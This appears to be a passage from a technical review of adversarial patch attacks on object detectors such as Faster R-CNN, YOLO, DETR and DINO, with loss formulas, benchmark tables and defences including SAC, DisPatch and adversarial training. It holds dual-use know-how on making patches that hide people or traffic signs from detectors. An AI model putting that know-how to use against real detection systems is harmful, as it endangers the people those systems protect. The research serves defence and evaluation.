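In the DPatch paper, Liu and colleagues write that an attack on a two-stage detector has to prevent correct proposals, and that the patch's region should become the only valid one. DAG and ShapeShifter contradict the first requirement, since both defeated Faster R-CNN with a loss on class scores alone. Their perturbations also pass through the shared backbone and may have disturbed the proposals, but neither attack had a loss that targeted them.

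Liu and colleagues train DPatch on the detector's whole loss. They never train a patch without the RPN's terms, or with only those terms, so their experiments don't show whether the attack works mainly through the RPN. Their map of regions clustering near the patch doesn't show this either, since the regions may be final boxes instead of proposals.

DPatch also worked on YOLO, which has no RPN but does give each box a confidence score, and in later versions a separate objectness score. Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *TOG*, show how far an attack on YOLOv3 can get with this score. They set the list of true objects to empty and minimise the detector's ordinary loss. Every term that depends on a true object then disappears, and only the penalty for objectness remains:

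$$L_{\text{empty}} = \lambda_{\text{noobj}} \sum_{i=1}^{S} -\log(1 - \hat{C}_i),$$

where $\hat{C}_i$ is the objectness of candidate box $i$. With noise over the whole image, and no pixel value changed by more than 3.1% of the range, this lowered the mAP of YOLOv3 on Pascal VOC from 83.43% to 0.31%.

DPatch's replacement ground truth differs from this empty list by one entry, the patch. Written for YOLOv3, with the patch assigned to box $k$, its loss would be

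$$L_{\text{DPatch}} = \lambda_{\text{noobj}} \sum_{i \neq k} -\log(1 - \hat{C}_i) \; - \log \hat{C}_k \; + \; \text{box and class terms for } k.$$

The first term suppresses detections of everything except the patch, and the rest promotes detection of the patch. On Faster R-CNN, the RPN's loss has a similar effect, although it samples only 256 anchors per step. DPatch is therefore more accurately described as an attack on objectness, boxes and classes together than as an attack on region proposals. The success on YOLOv3 also shows that suppressing objectness can work when the noise covers the objects. Lee and Kolter suspected that the patch's own entry dominates DPatch's loss. The YOLOv3 result doesn't answer that objection, because the empty list has no such entry.

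A patch can damage Faster R-CNN even when it was trained on a detector that has no RPN. The "person" patch that Liu and colleagues trained on YOLO reduced Faster R-CNN to 1.72%, but extreme pixel values may have contributed to that result. In a cleaner test by Wu and colleagues, a patch trained on YOLOv2 lowered the "person" AP of their Faster R-CNN with a feature pyramid to 21.5%, slightly below the 23.5% for a patch trained on that detector itself. Training against the RPN therefore gave no advantage, even on the detector that has one. The Faster R-CNN patch lowered YOLOv2's AP to 22.6%, compared with 10.7% for YOLOv2's own patch. These patches covered part of the person, so the result may not hold for a patch in a corner.

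Other researchers don't classify DPatch as a pure proposal attack. Wu and colleagues say it causes misclassification. Chow and colleagues say it adds false objects, and they list it as usable on both one-stage and two-stage detectors, whereas they list R-AP as unusable on one-stage detectors because it needs an RPN. Both groups base their descriptions of DPatch on the original paper, not on new tests.

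One could locate the failure by exchanging proposals between a clean image and a patched one. The second stage accepts any list of boxes, as it did when Girshick's detector took its proposals from an outside program. Suppose Faster R-CNN finds a dog in the clean image but misses it when the patch is present. The exchange would then give these results:

| Feature map from | Proposals from | If only the proposals failed | If only the second stage failed |
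|---|---|---|---|
| patched image | clean image | dog found | dog missed |
| clean image | patched image | dog missed | dog found |

If the detector misses the dog in both rows, the patch has damaged both stages. If it finds the dog in both, it misses the dog only when the two disturbances occur together. Liu and colleagues report no such test, and their mAP scores are consistent with any of these outcomes.

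## How do two-stage detectors fare against printed patches, and what protects them?

DPatch is supposed to hide objects that the patch doesn't touch. The closest thing to a printed test of that effect is Lee and Kolter's webcam demonstration, which used YOLOv3. Larger tests of printed patches on Faster R-CNN have instead measured whether the detector reports the patch itself as an object and whether it misses a person wearing the patch.

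### Printed patches in 1,011 photographs

In *APRICOT*, Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) collected 1,011 photographs of printed patches. They made 60 patches, one round and one square for each combination of ten COCO classes and three detectors. The detectors were Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone and the one-stage detectors SSD and RetinaNet. They trained the patches under random positions, sizes and rotations, using a modified version of ShapeShifter, the stop-sign attack of Chen and colleagues. Each patch measured 10 inches across. Twenty volunteers photographed the patches in public places with their phones, and a patch usually filled about 2% of the picture.

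An attack counted as a success if the detector reported a box with a confidence above 0.3 and an IoU of at least 0.1 with the patch. The table gives the percentage of photographs in which the box had the chosen class, followed by the percentage in which it had any class:

| Patch trained on | Faster R-CNN | SSD | RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 17 / 43 | 0 / 15 | 5 / 34 |
| SSD | 14 / 39 | 6 / 20 | 4 / 30 |
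| RetinaNet | 1 / 33 | 0 / 15 | 3 / 29 |

Faster R-CNN was the easiest of the three to fool. Even patches made for SSD worked better on Faster R-CNN than on SSD, perhaps because SSD works on smaller images, in which a distant patch loses more detail. The second number in each cell is weaker evidence of an attack, because detectors often labelled square patches "kite" and round ones "doughnut" or "frisbee", and might give the same labels to a brightly coloured board without an adversarial pattern. Braunegg and colleagues did not photograph such a board for comparison.

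Faster R-CNN patches pasted digitally into COCO images made the detector report the chosen class in 50% of cases, compared with 17% for the printed ones. Patch size, rather than printing, explains the gap. Two thirds of the digital patches filled more than 10% of the image, whereas only 11 of the 344 printed ones did, and all 11 succeeded. Among patches below 10%, the printed ones succeeded in 15% of photographs and the digital ones in 7% of images.

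Like Armory's D-APRICOT images, the photographs have no labels for the real objects in them, so they can't show whether the detector missed any.

In *DISPATCH*, Ma, Aldeen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a printed patch hides its wearer. DisPatch is a defence, despite its name's similarity to DPatch. They trained patches against YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, printed them 12 inches square, attached them to a person and selected 600 video frames. YOLOv3 missed the person in 80% to 100% of frames, depending on the lighting, and Faster R-CNN in 36% to 43%.

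These rates probably overstate how often the detectors missed the person entirely. Ma and colleagues counted a miss whenever no correct box had a confidence above 0.9, so a person detected at 0.85 confidence counted as missed. The high threshold may also have favoured Faster R-CNN. YOLOv3 multiplies an objectness score by a class probability, so its final scores tend to be lower even when it recognises a person well.

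### Patches on traffic signs

The REAP benchmark of Hingun and colleagues renders patches digitally onto 14,651 real traffic signs. To check the rendering, they photographed 44 pairs of signs with and without a printed patch, and chose the methods that best reproduced the printed ones. Their attack is a modified DPatch that sits on the sign it is meant to hide. Besides Faster R-CNN, they tested the one-stage detector YOLOF and DINO, a detector built on a transformer, a network that can relate every part of an image to every other. DINO has no RPN. Each cell gives the percentage of signs missed or misclassified, followed by the mAP:

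| Patches on the sign | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4.3 / 72.9 | 18.5 / 54.8 | 14.1 / 68.2 |
| one, 10 × 10 inches | 15.4 / 59.4 | 33.7 / 43.5 | 32.0 / 60.4 |
| one, 10 × 20 inches | 22.4 / 46.5 | 42.7 / 36.6 | 35.4 / 52.6 |
| two, 10 × 20 inches | 50.0 / 18.2 | 72.8 / 19.4 | 62.8 / 39.5 |

Failure rate and mAP rank the designs differently. With the smallest patch, Faster R-CNN failed on 11 more signs per hundred, YOLOF on 15 more and DINO on 18 more, so Faster R-CNN looks the most robust. But with the two large patches, Faster R-CNN lost 75% of its mAP and DINO only 42%. As in the Armory tests, the confidence threshold may explain the difference, if many of DINO's correct boxes scored just below it.

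Hingun and colleagues' conclusion that existing patch attacks fail on most images holds for the smallest patch but not for the largest. In the simpler version of the benchmark, with 11 classes of sign, attacks with two large patches succeeded on 82% of the signs that Faster R-CNN had detected, 86% for YOLOF and 84% for DINO. Size alone may account for part of this, since two large patches cover about 37% of a 36-inch-wide stop sign, compared with 9% for the smallest patch.

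An attacker with more than the five training photographs per class, or 50 in the simpler version, might do better.

### Do detectors without proposals resist better?

In August 2025, Zheng, Sun and colleagues compared 11 detectors and 11 defences under 13 patch attacks in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*. They trained patches separately against each detector and measured the AP for "person". Without a defence, Faster R-CNN scored 46.4% under attack, and Mask R-CNN, the other two-stage detector, scored 28.9%. The eight one-stage detectors averaged 32.3%, ranging from 14.7% for CenterNet to 65.1% for YOLOv7. Deformable DETR, the only transformer detector, had the lowest AP at 4.6%.

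These scores are measured under attack and don't show how far each detector dropped from its clean score, so a detector with a higher clean score starts with an advantage. Even so, scores within the one-stage group differ by far more than the gap between the group averages of 32.3% and 37.6%.

Ma and colleagues found the opposite for transformers. Under a noise-like patch trained against each detector, the person score of DETR, an earlier relative of Deformable DETR, fell from 94.5% to 65.6%, while Faster R-CNN fell from 96.3% to 51.0% and YOLOv3 from 91.0% to 49.8%. DETR also kept the highest score under a natural-looking patch and under a texture that simulates clothing. They added all three patterns to the photographs digitally. Since one transformer detector did worst in one study and another did best in the next, and neither has an RPN, the absence of a proposal stage doesn't predict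 the outcome.

The most controlled comparison used no patches at all. Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, published in February 2026, compared attacks that add faint noise to the whole image. They left patches out because an attacker pays for a patch in size and visibility, which their measures of noise don't capture. The strongest attack, OSFD, distorts the internal features on which a detector relies. When they computed its noise on YOLOv3 and applied it to the other detectors, the share of mAP lost was as follows:

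| Detector | Design | Backbone | mAP lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | one-stage | ResNet-50 | 92.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | two-stage | ResNet-50 | 90.7 |
| DETR | transformer | ResNet-50 | 89.5 |
| Mask R-CNN | two-stage | Swin-T | 85.5 |
| YOLOX | one-stage | CSPNet | 84.3 |
| DINO | transformer | Swin-L | 27.3 |

The first three detectors have different designs but share a backbone, and their losses differ by only 3 points. This supports the earlier evidence that attacks transfer mainly through the backbone. DETR lost nearly as much as Faster R-CNN, so Winter and colleagues' conclusion that current attacks fail to transfer to transformer-based detectors is true only of DINO. DINO's transformer backbone doesn't explain its result by itself, because Mask R-CNN has a smaller version of it. The benchmark includes no noise made for DINO, so its robustness to such noise is unknown.

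Neither benchmark measures how well detectors withstand a DPatch-style attack. Winter and colleagues mention DPatch only in their survey of earlier work. Zheng and colleagues do not cite it, and they describe patch attacks on detectors as placing an optimised patch on an object. REAP included a version of DPatch, but it also placed the patch on the target. No comparison of detector designs has tested a patch in the corner of the image.

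### Finding the patch and covering it

A defender can find the patch, paint over it and give the cleaned image to an unchanged detector. Printed patches are easy to spot. Braunegg and colleagues trained a separate Faster R-CNN on synthetic images with pasted patches, and it detected the printed patches in the APRICOT photographs with an AP of 94.3%. It still reached 93.6% when they trained it on squares and circles of random noise instead of patches. The network had evidently learned to find colourful, highly textured shapes, so it might miss a patch that looks like an ordinary picture.

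The best-known defence of this kind is *Segment and Complete* (SAC), by Liu and colleagues, who are not the DPatch team. A segmentation network marks each pixel as patch or not patch. Its mask may have holes, so a second step fills them in on the assumption that the patch is a square of one of a few known sizes. For a square $Q$ of side $s$, let $d(M, Q)$ be the number of pixels on which the network's mask $M$ and the square disagree. SAC covers every square for which

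$$\frac{d(M, Q)}{s^2} \leq \gamma.$$

If the true patch meets this condition, SAC always covers all of it. With a patch 100 pixels wide and $\gamma = 0.1$, the network can misjudge up to 1,000 pixels and SAC still covers the whole patch. But even if the network marks the patch perfectly, squares shifted by up to 5 pixels also qualify, so SAC covers 5 extra pixels of the image on each side. When no square qualifies, SAC raises $\gamma$ in steps until one does, or concludes that the image has no patch.

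The segmentation network is itself open to attack. Liu and colleagues therefore trained it further on patches computed to spoil its mask. They then tested the complete defence against an attacker who knows it and optimises the patch against the segmentation network and the detector together. This is called an adaptive attack. The results below are for Faster R-CNN on 1,000 COCO images, with a 100-pixel patch made for each image, and give mAP in percent:

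| Defence | No patch | Attacker unaware of the defence | Attacker aware of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 49.0 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| JPEG compression | 45.6 | 37.2 | 18.0 |
| blurring | 46.0 | 38.1 | 17.5 |
| smoothing of sharp textures | 42.7 | 35.2 | 15.9 |
| adversarial training | 40.2 | 18.6 | 18.6 |
| SAC | 49.0 | 45.0 | 44.0 |

Three simple defences looked useful until the attacker took them into account, whereas SAC lost only one more point against such an attacker. Most of this resistance comes from the extra training, since without it and the second step, the segmentation network reached only 18.7% against the same kind of attacker. Liu and colleagues also tested SAC against DPatch, which it had not been trained on, and report that Faster R-CNN's mAP stayed above 40%.

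Each patch was placed at a random position in the image, so the test includes patches away from objects, though these were not scored separately. Masking should help most with these patches, such as one in a corner of the image, because covering them doesn't hide any part of an object. When a patch is on a person's chest, part of the person stays hidden after masking.

The evidence on printed patches is weaker. With SAC, the rate at which Faster R-CNN detected an APRICOT patch as the patch's target class fell from 7.97% to 2.17%, or from 11 of 138 photographs to 3. Liu and colleagues had trained the segmentation network on other APRICOT photographs, which helped it recognise the patches in the test, and patches that have already been photographed can't be adapted to a defence.

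Later tests by other groups are less favourable to SAC. Zheng and colleagues found that it raised Faster R-CNN's person AP from 46.4% to 65.8% on average, compared with 85.8% for NAPGuard, which detects patches with a separate trained detector, and 84.0% for NutNet, which looks for image blocks that differ from ordinary photographs. Against one type of natural-looking patch, SAC left person AP unchanged at 73.5%. After they retrained SAC on their own, more varied collection of patches, it did better even against kinds of patches that were not in the collection. Under Wu and colleagues' "invisibility cloak" patches, for example, person AP rose from 4.2% to 71.3%, though Zheng and colleagues do not specify which detector produced these scores.

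They also list SAC among the defences that an informed attacker bypasses easily, which contradicts the 44.0% above. The two groups used different attacks, and a defence should be judged by its result against the strongest attack, so the 44.0% is better read as an upper limit. PAD, which looks for regions that don't fit the scene, held up much better in their adaptive test. But it needs about 30 seconds per image, and with printed patches it sometimes mistook people for patches and removed them.

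*Certified defences* offer a mathematical guarantee that holds even if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, as long as the patch stays within stated limits. ObjectSeeker, for example, masks different parts of the image in turn, so it doesn't need the patch's location. Zheng and colleagues found that, with one patch per image, it raised Faster R-CNN's person AP from 43.7% to 71.5%, well below NutNet's 86.1%. ObjectSeeker's guarantee covers attacks that hide objects, but not those that create false boxes on the patch.

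### Regenerating the image

When PAD replaced APRICOT patches with black pixels, Faster R-CNN and SSD sometimes detected the black area as an object instead. DisPatch therefore replaces suspicious pixels with plausible ones from a diffusion model, a network that learns to generate realistic images by removing noise step by step.

The model has to fill in each region from its surroundings, so it can't redraw the whole image at once. Ma and colleagues divide the image into a 32 by 32 checkerboard. In one pass the model redraws the white squares from the black ones, in another it redraws the black squares from the white ones, and DisPatch combines the new squares into a complete second image. It then measures how much each pixel has changed:

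$$D_{ij} = \lVert I_{ij} - \tilde{I}_{ij} \rVert_2,$$

where $I$ is the original image and $\tilde{I}$ the regenerated one. A model trained on ordinary photographs should reproduce a lawn or a wall fairly closely, but not the odd pattern of a patch. After smoothing these differences, DisPatch sorts the pixels into two groups, those that changed little and those that changed a lot, and replaces only the second group.

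This sorting always produces two groups, even in an image without a patch, so DisPatch normally replaces some harmless pixels too. On clean images, this hardly changed Faster R-CNN's mAP and lowered its average recall only slightly, from 72.2% to 70.5%.

These are Faster R-CNN's mAP scores for photographs in which every person carries a patch or texture trained against that detector:

| Defence | No attack | Noise-like patch | Natural-looking patch | Clothing texture |
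|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 96.3 | 51.0 | 71.3 | 59.8 |
| ObjectSeeker | 88.6 | 18.4 | 27.4 | 54.7 |
| SAC | 94.2 | 59.7 | 73.2 | 57.4 |
| PAD | 96.4 | 91.4 | 90.1 | 88.8 |
| DisPatch | 96.5 | 93.2 | 90.6 | 81.8 |

ObjectSeeker did worse than no defence because its guarantee assumes a single patch per image, and most of these photographs contain several. A DPatch would meet that assumption. SAC again helped little. DisPatch did slightly better than PAD against patches but worse against the texture, and it takes about a third of a second per image.

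The defense also worked on the printed patches. The share of frames in which Faster R-CNN missed the person fell from 36–43% to 0–9%. On 873 APRICOT photographs, the rate at which Faster R-CNN reported the chosen class fell from 17.1% to 1.7%. However, it still reported some object at the patch's location in 32.7% of the photographs, down from 58.9%. Ma and colleagues call the APRICOT test white-box, but Braunegg and colleagues had trained the patches on copies of these detectors with different weights.

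Ma and colleagues assume that the attacker knows about DisPatch, and they report that it is strongly robust to adaptive attacks. Zheng and colleagues did not test DisPatch, but their results provide some indirect support. They found that DIFFender, an older diffusion defence, resisted informed attackers better than NutNet did. They attribute this to the randomness of the images DIFFender generates, which makes it hard to optimise a patch against them.

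Because DisPatch regenerates the entire image, it should handle a patch in the corner as it does a patch anywhere else, but the published results don't test this. The hiding attacks put the patch on the person, and the tests on APRICOT photographs measure only whether the detector reports the patch, not whether it can again detect objects elsewhere in the image.

### Training the detector on attacked images

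Adversarial training changes the detector instead of the image. The defender repeatedly computes new patches against the current weights and trains the detector to give the right answer despite them. An attacker who knows the defence computes a patch against the finished detector, so an ordinary white-box test is already adaptive.

The training worked well on traffic signs. With the smallest patch, Hingun and colleagues' trained Faster R-CNN failed on 3.8% of signs, compared with 15.4% for the ordinary one. With two large patches, the failure rates were 13.9% and 50.0%. The trained detector's mAP on clean images didn't fall. In the 11-class version, the success rate of the smallest patch dropped from 39.2% to 5.1%, and an attacker who made a new patch for every sign reached 16.0%. The protection was much weaker against large patches, which still succeeded on 53.6% of signs.

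The gain for DINO was larger but suspicious. After adversarial training, it missed 9.4% of signs without a patch but only 1.8% of signs with the smallest patch. Hingun and colleagues suspect that it overfit to certain patches. It may have learned to treat a patch as evidence that a sign is present.

The same idea helped little in *Segment and Complete*, where adversarial training raised Faster R-CNN's mAP under attack only from 14.4% to 18.6% and lowered it by almost 9 points on clean images. On the printed APRICOT patches, the adversarially trained detector did slightly worse than the ordinary one. Liu and colleagues had to limit training to ten passes through the data because each pass took 32 hours on ten graphics processors, and they note that longer training might help.

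Training time may not be the only reason. Hingun and colleagues put the patch on the sign in every test, and their detector only has to recognise traffic signs, whereas Liu and colleagues put it anywhere in scenes with 80 classes of object. Saha and colleagues also had poor results with corner patches on YOLOv2, where a detector trained on attacked images scored lower under attack than the ordinary one. The limited evidence suggests that adversarial training protects objects that carry a patch better than objects at a distance from one. Saha and colleagues showed that restricting the receptive field does protect distant objects from changes of context, but it greatly reduces accuracy on clean images.

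Winter and colleagues looked for the best training mixture, again with noise over the whole image. For YOLOv3, a mixture of 75% OSFD images and 25% images from EBAD, an attack that changes labels, raised mAP under OSFD from 6.6% to 68.9%, while clean mAP fell from 75.8% to 73.0%. These results probably don't show how the detector would fare against an informed attacker. Further training on unattacked photographs also raised mAP under a weak version of EBAD, from 22.0% to 48.7%, which would be surprising if they had recomputed the noise for each retrained detector. They did not test whether a detector trained on faint noise also withstands a patch.
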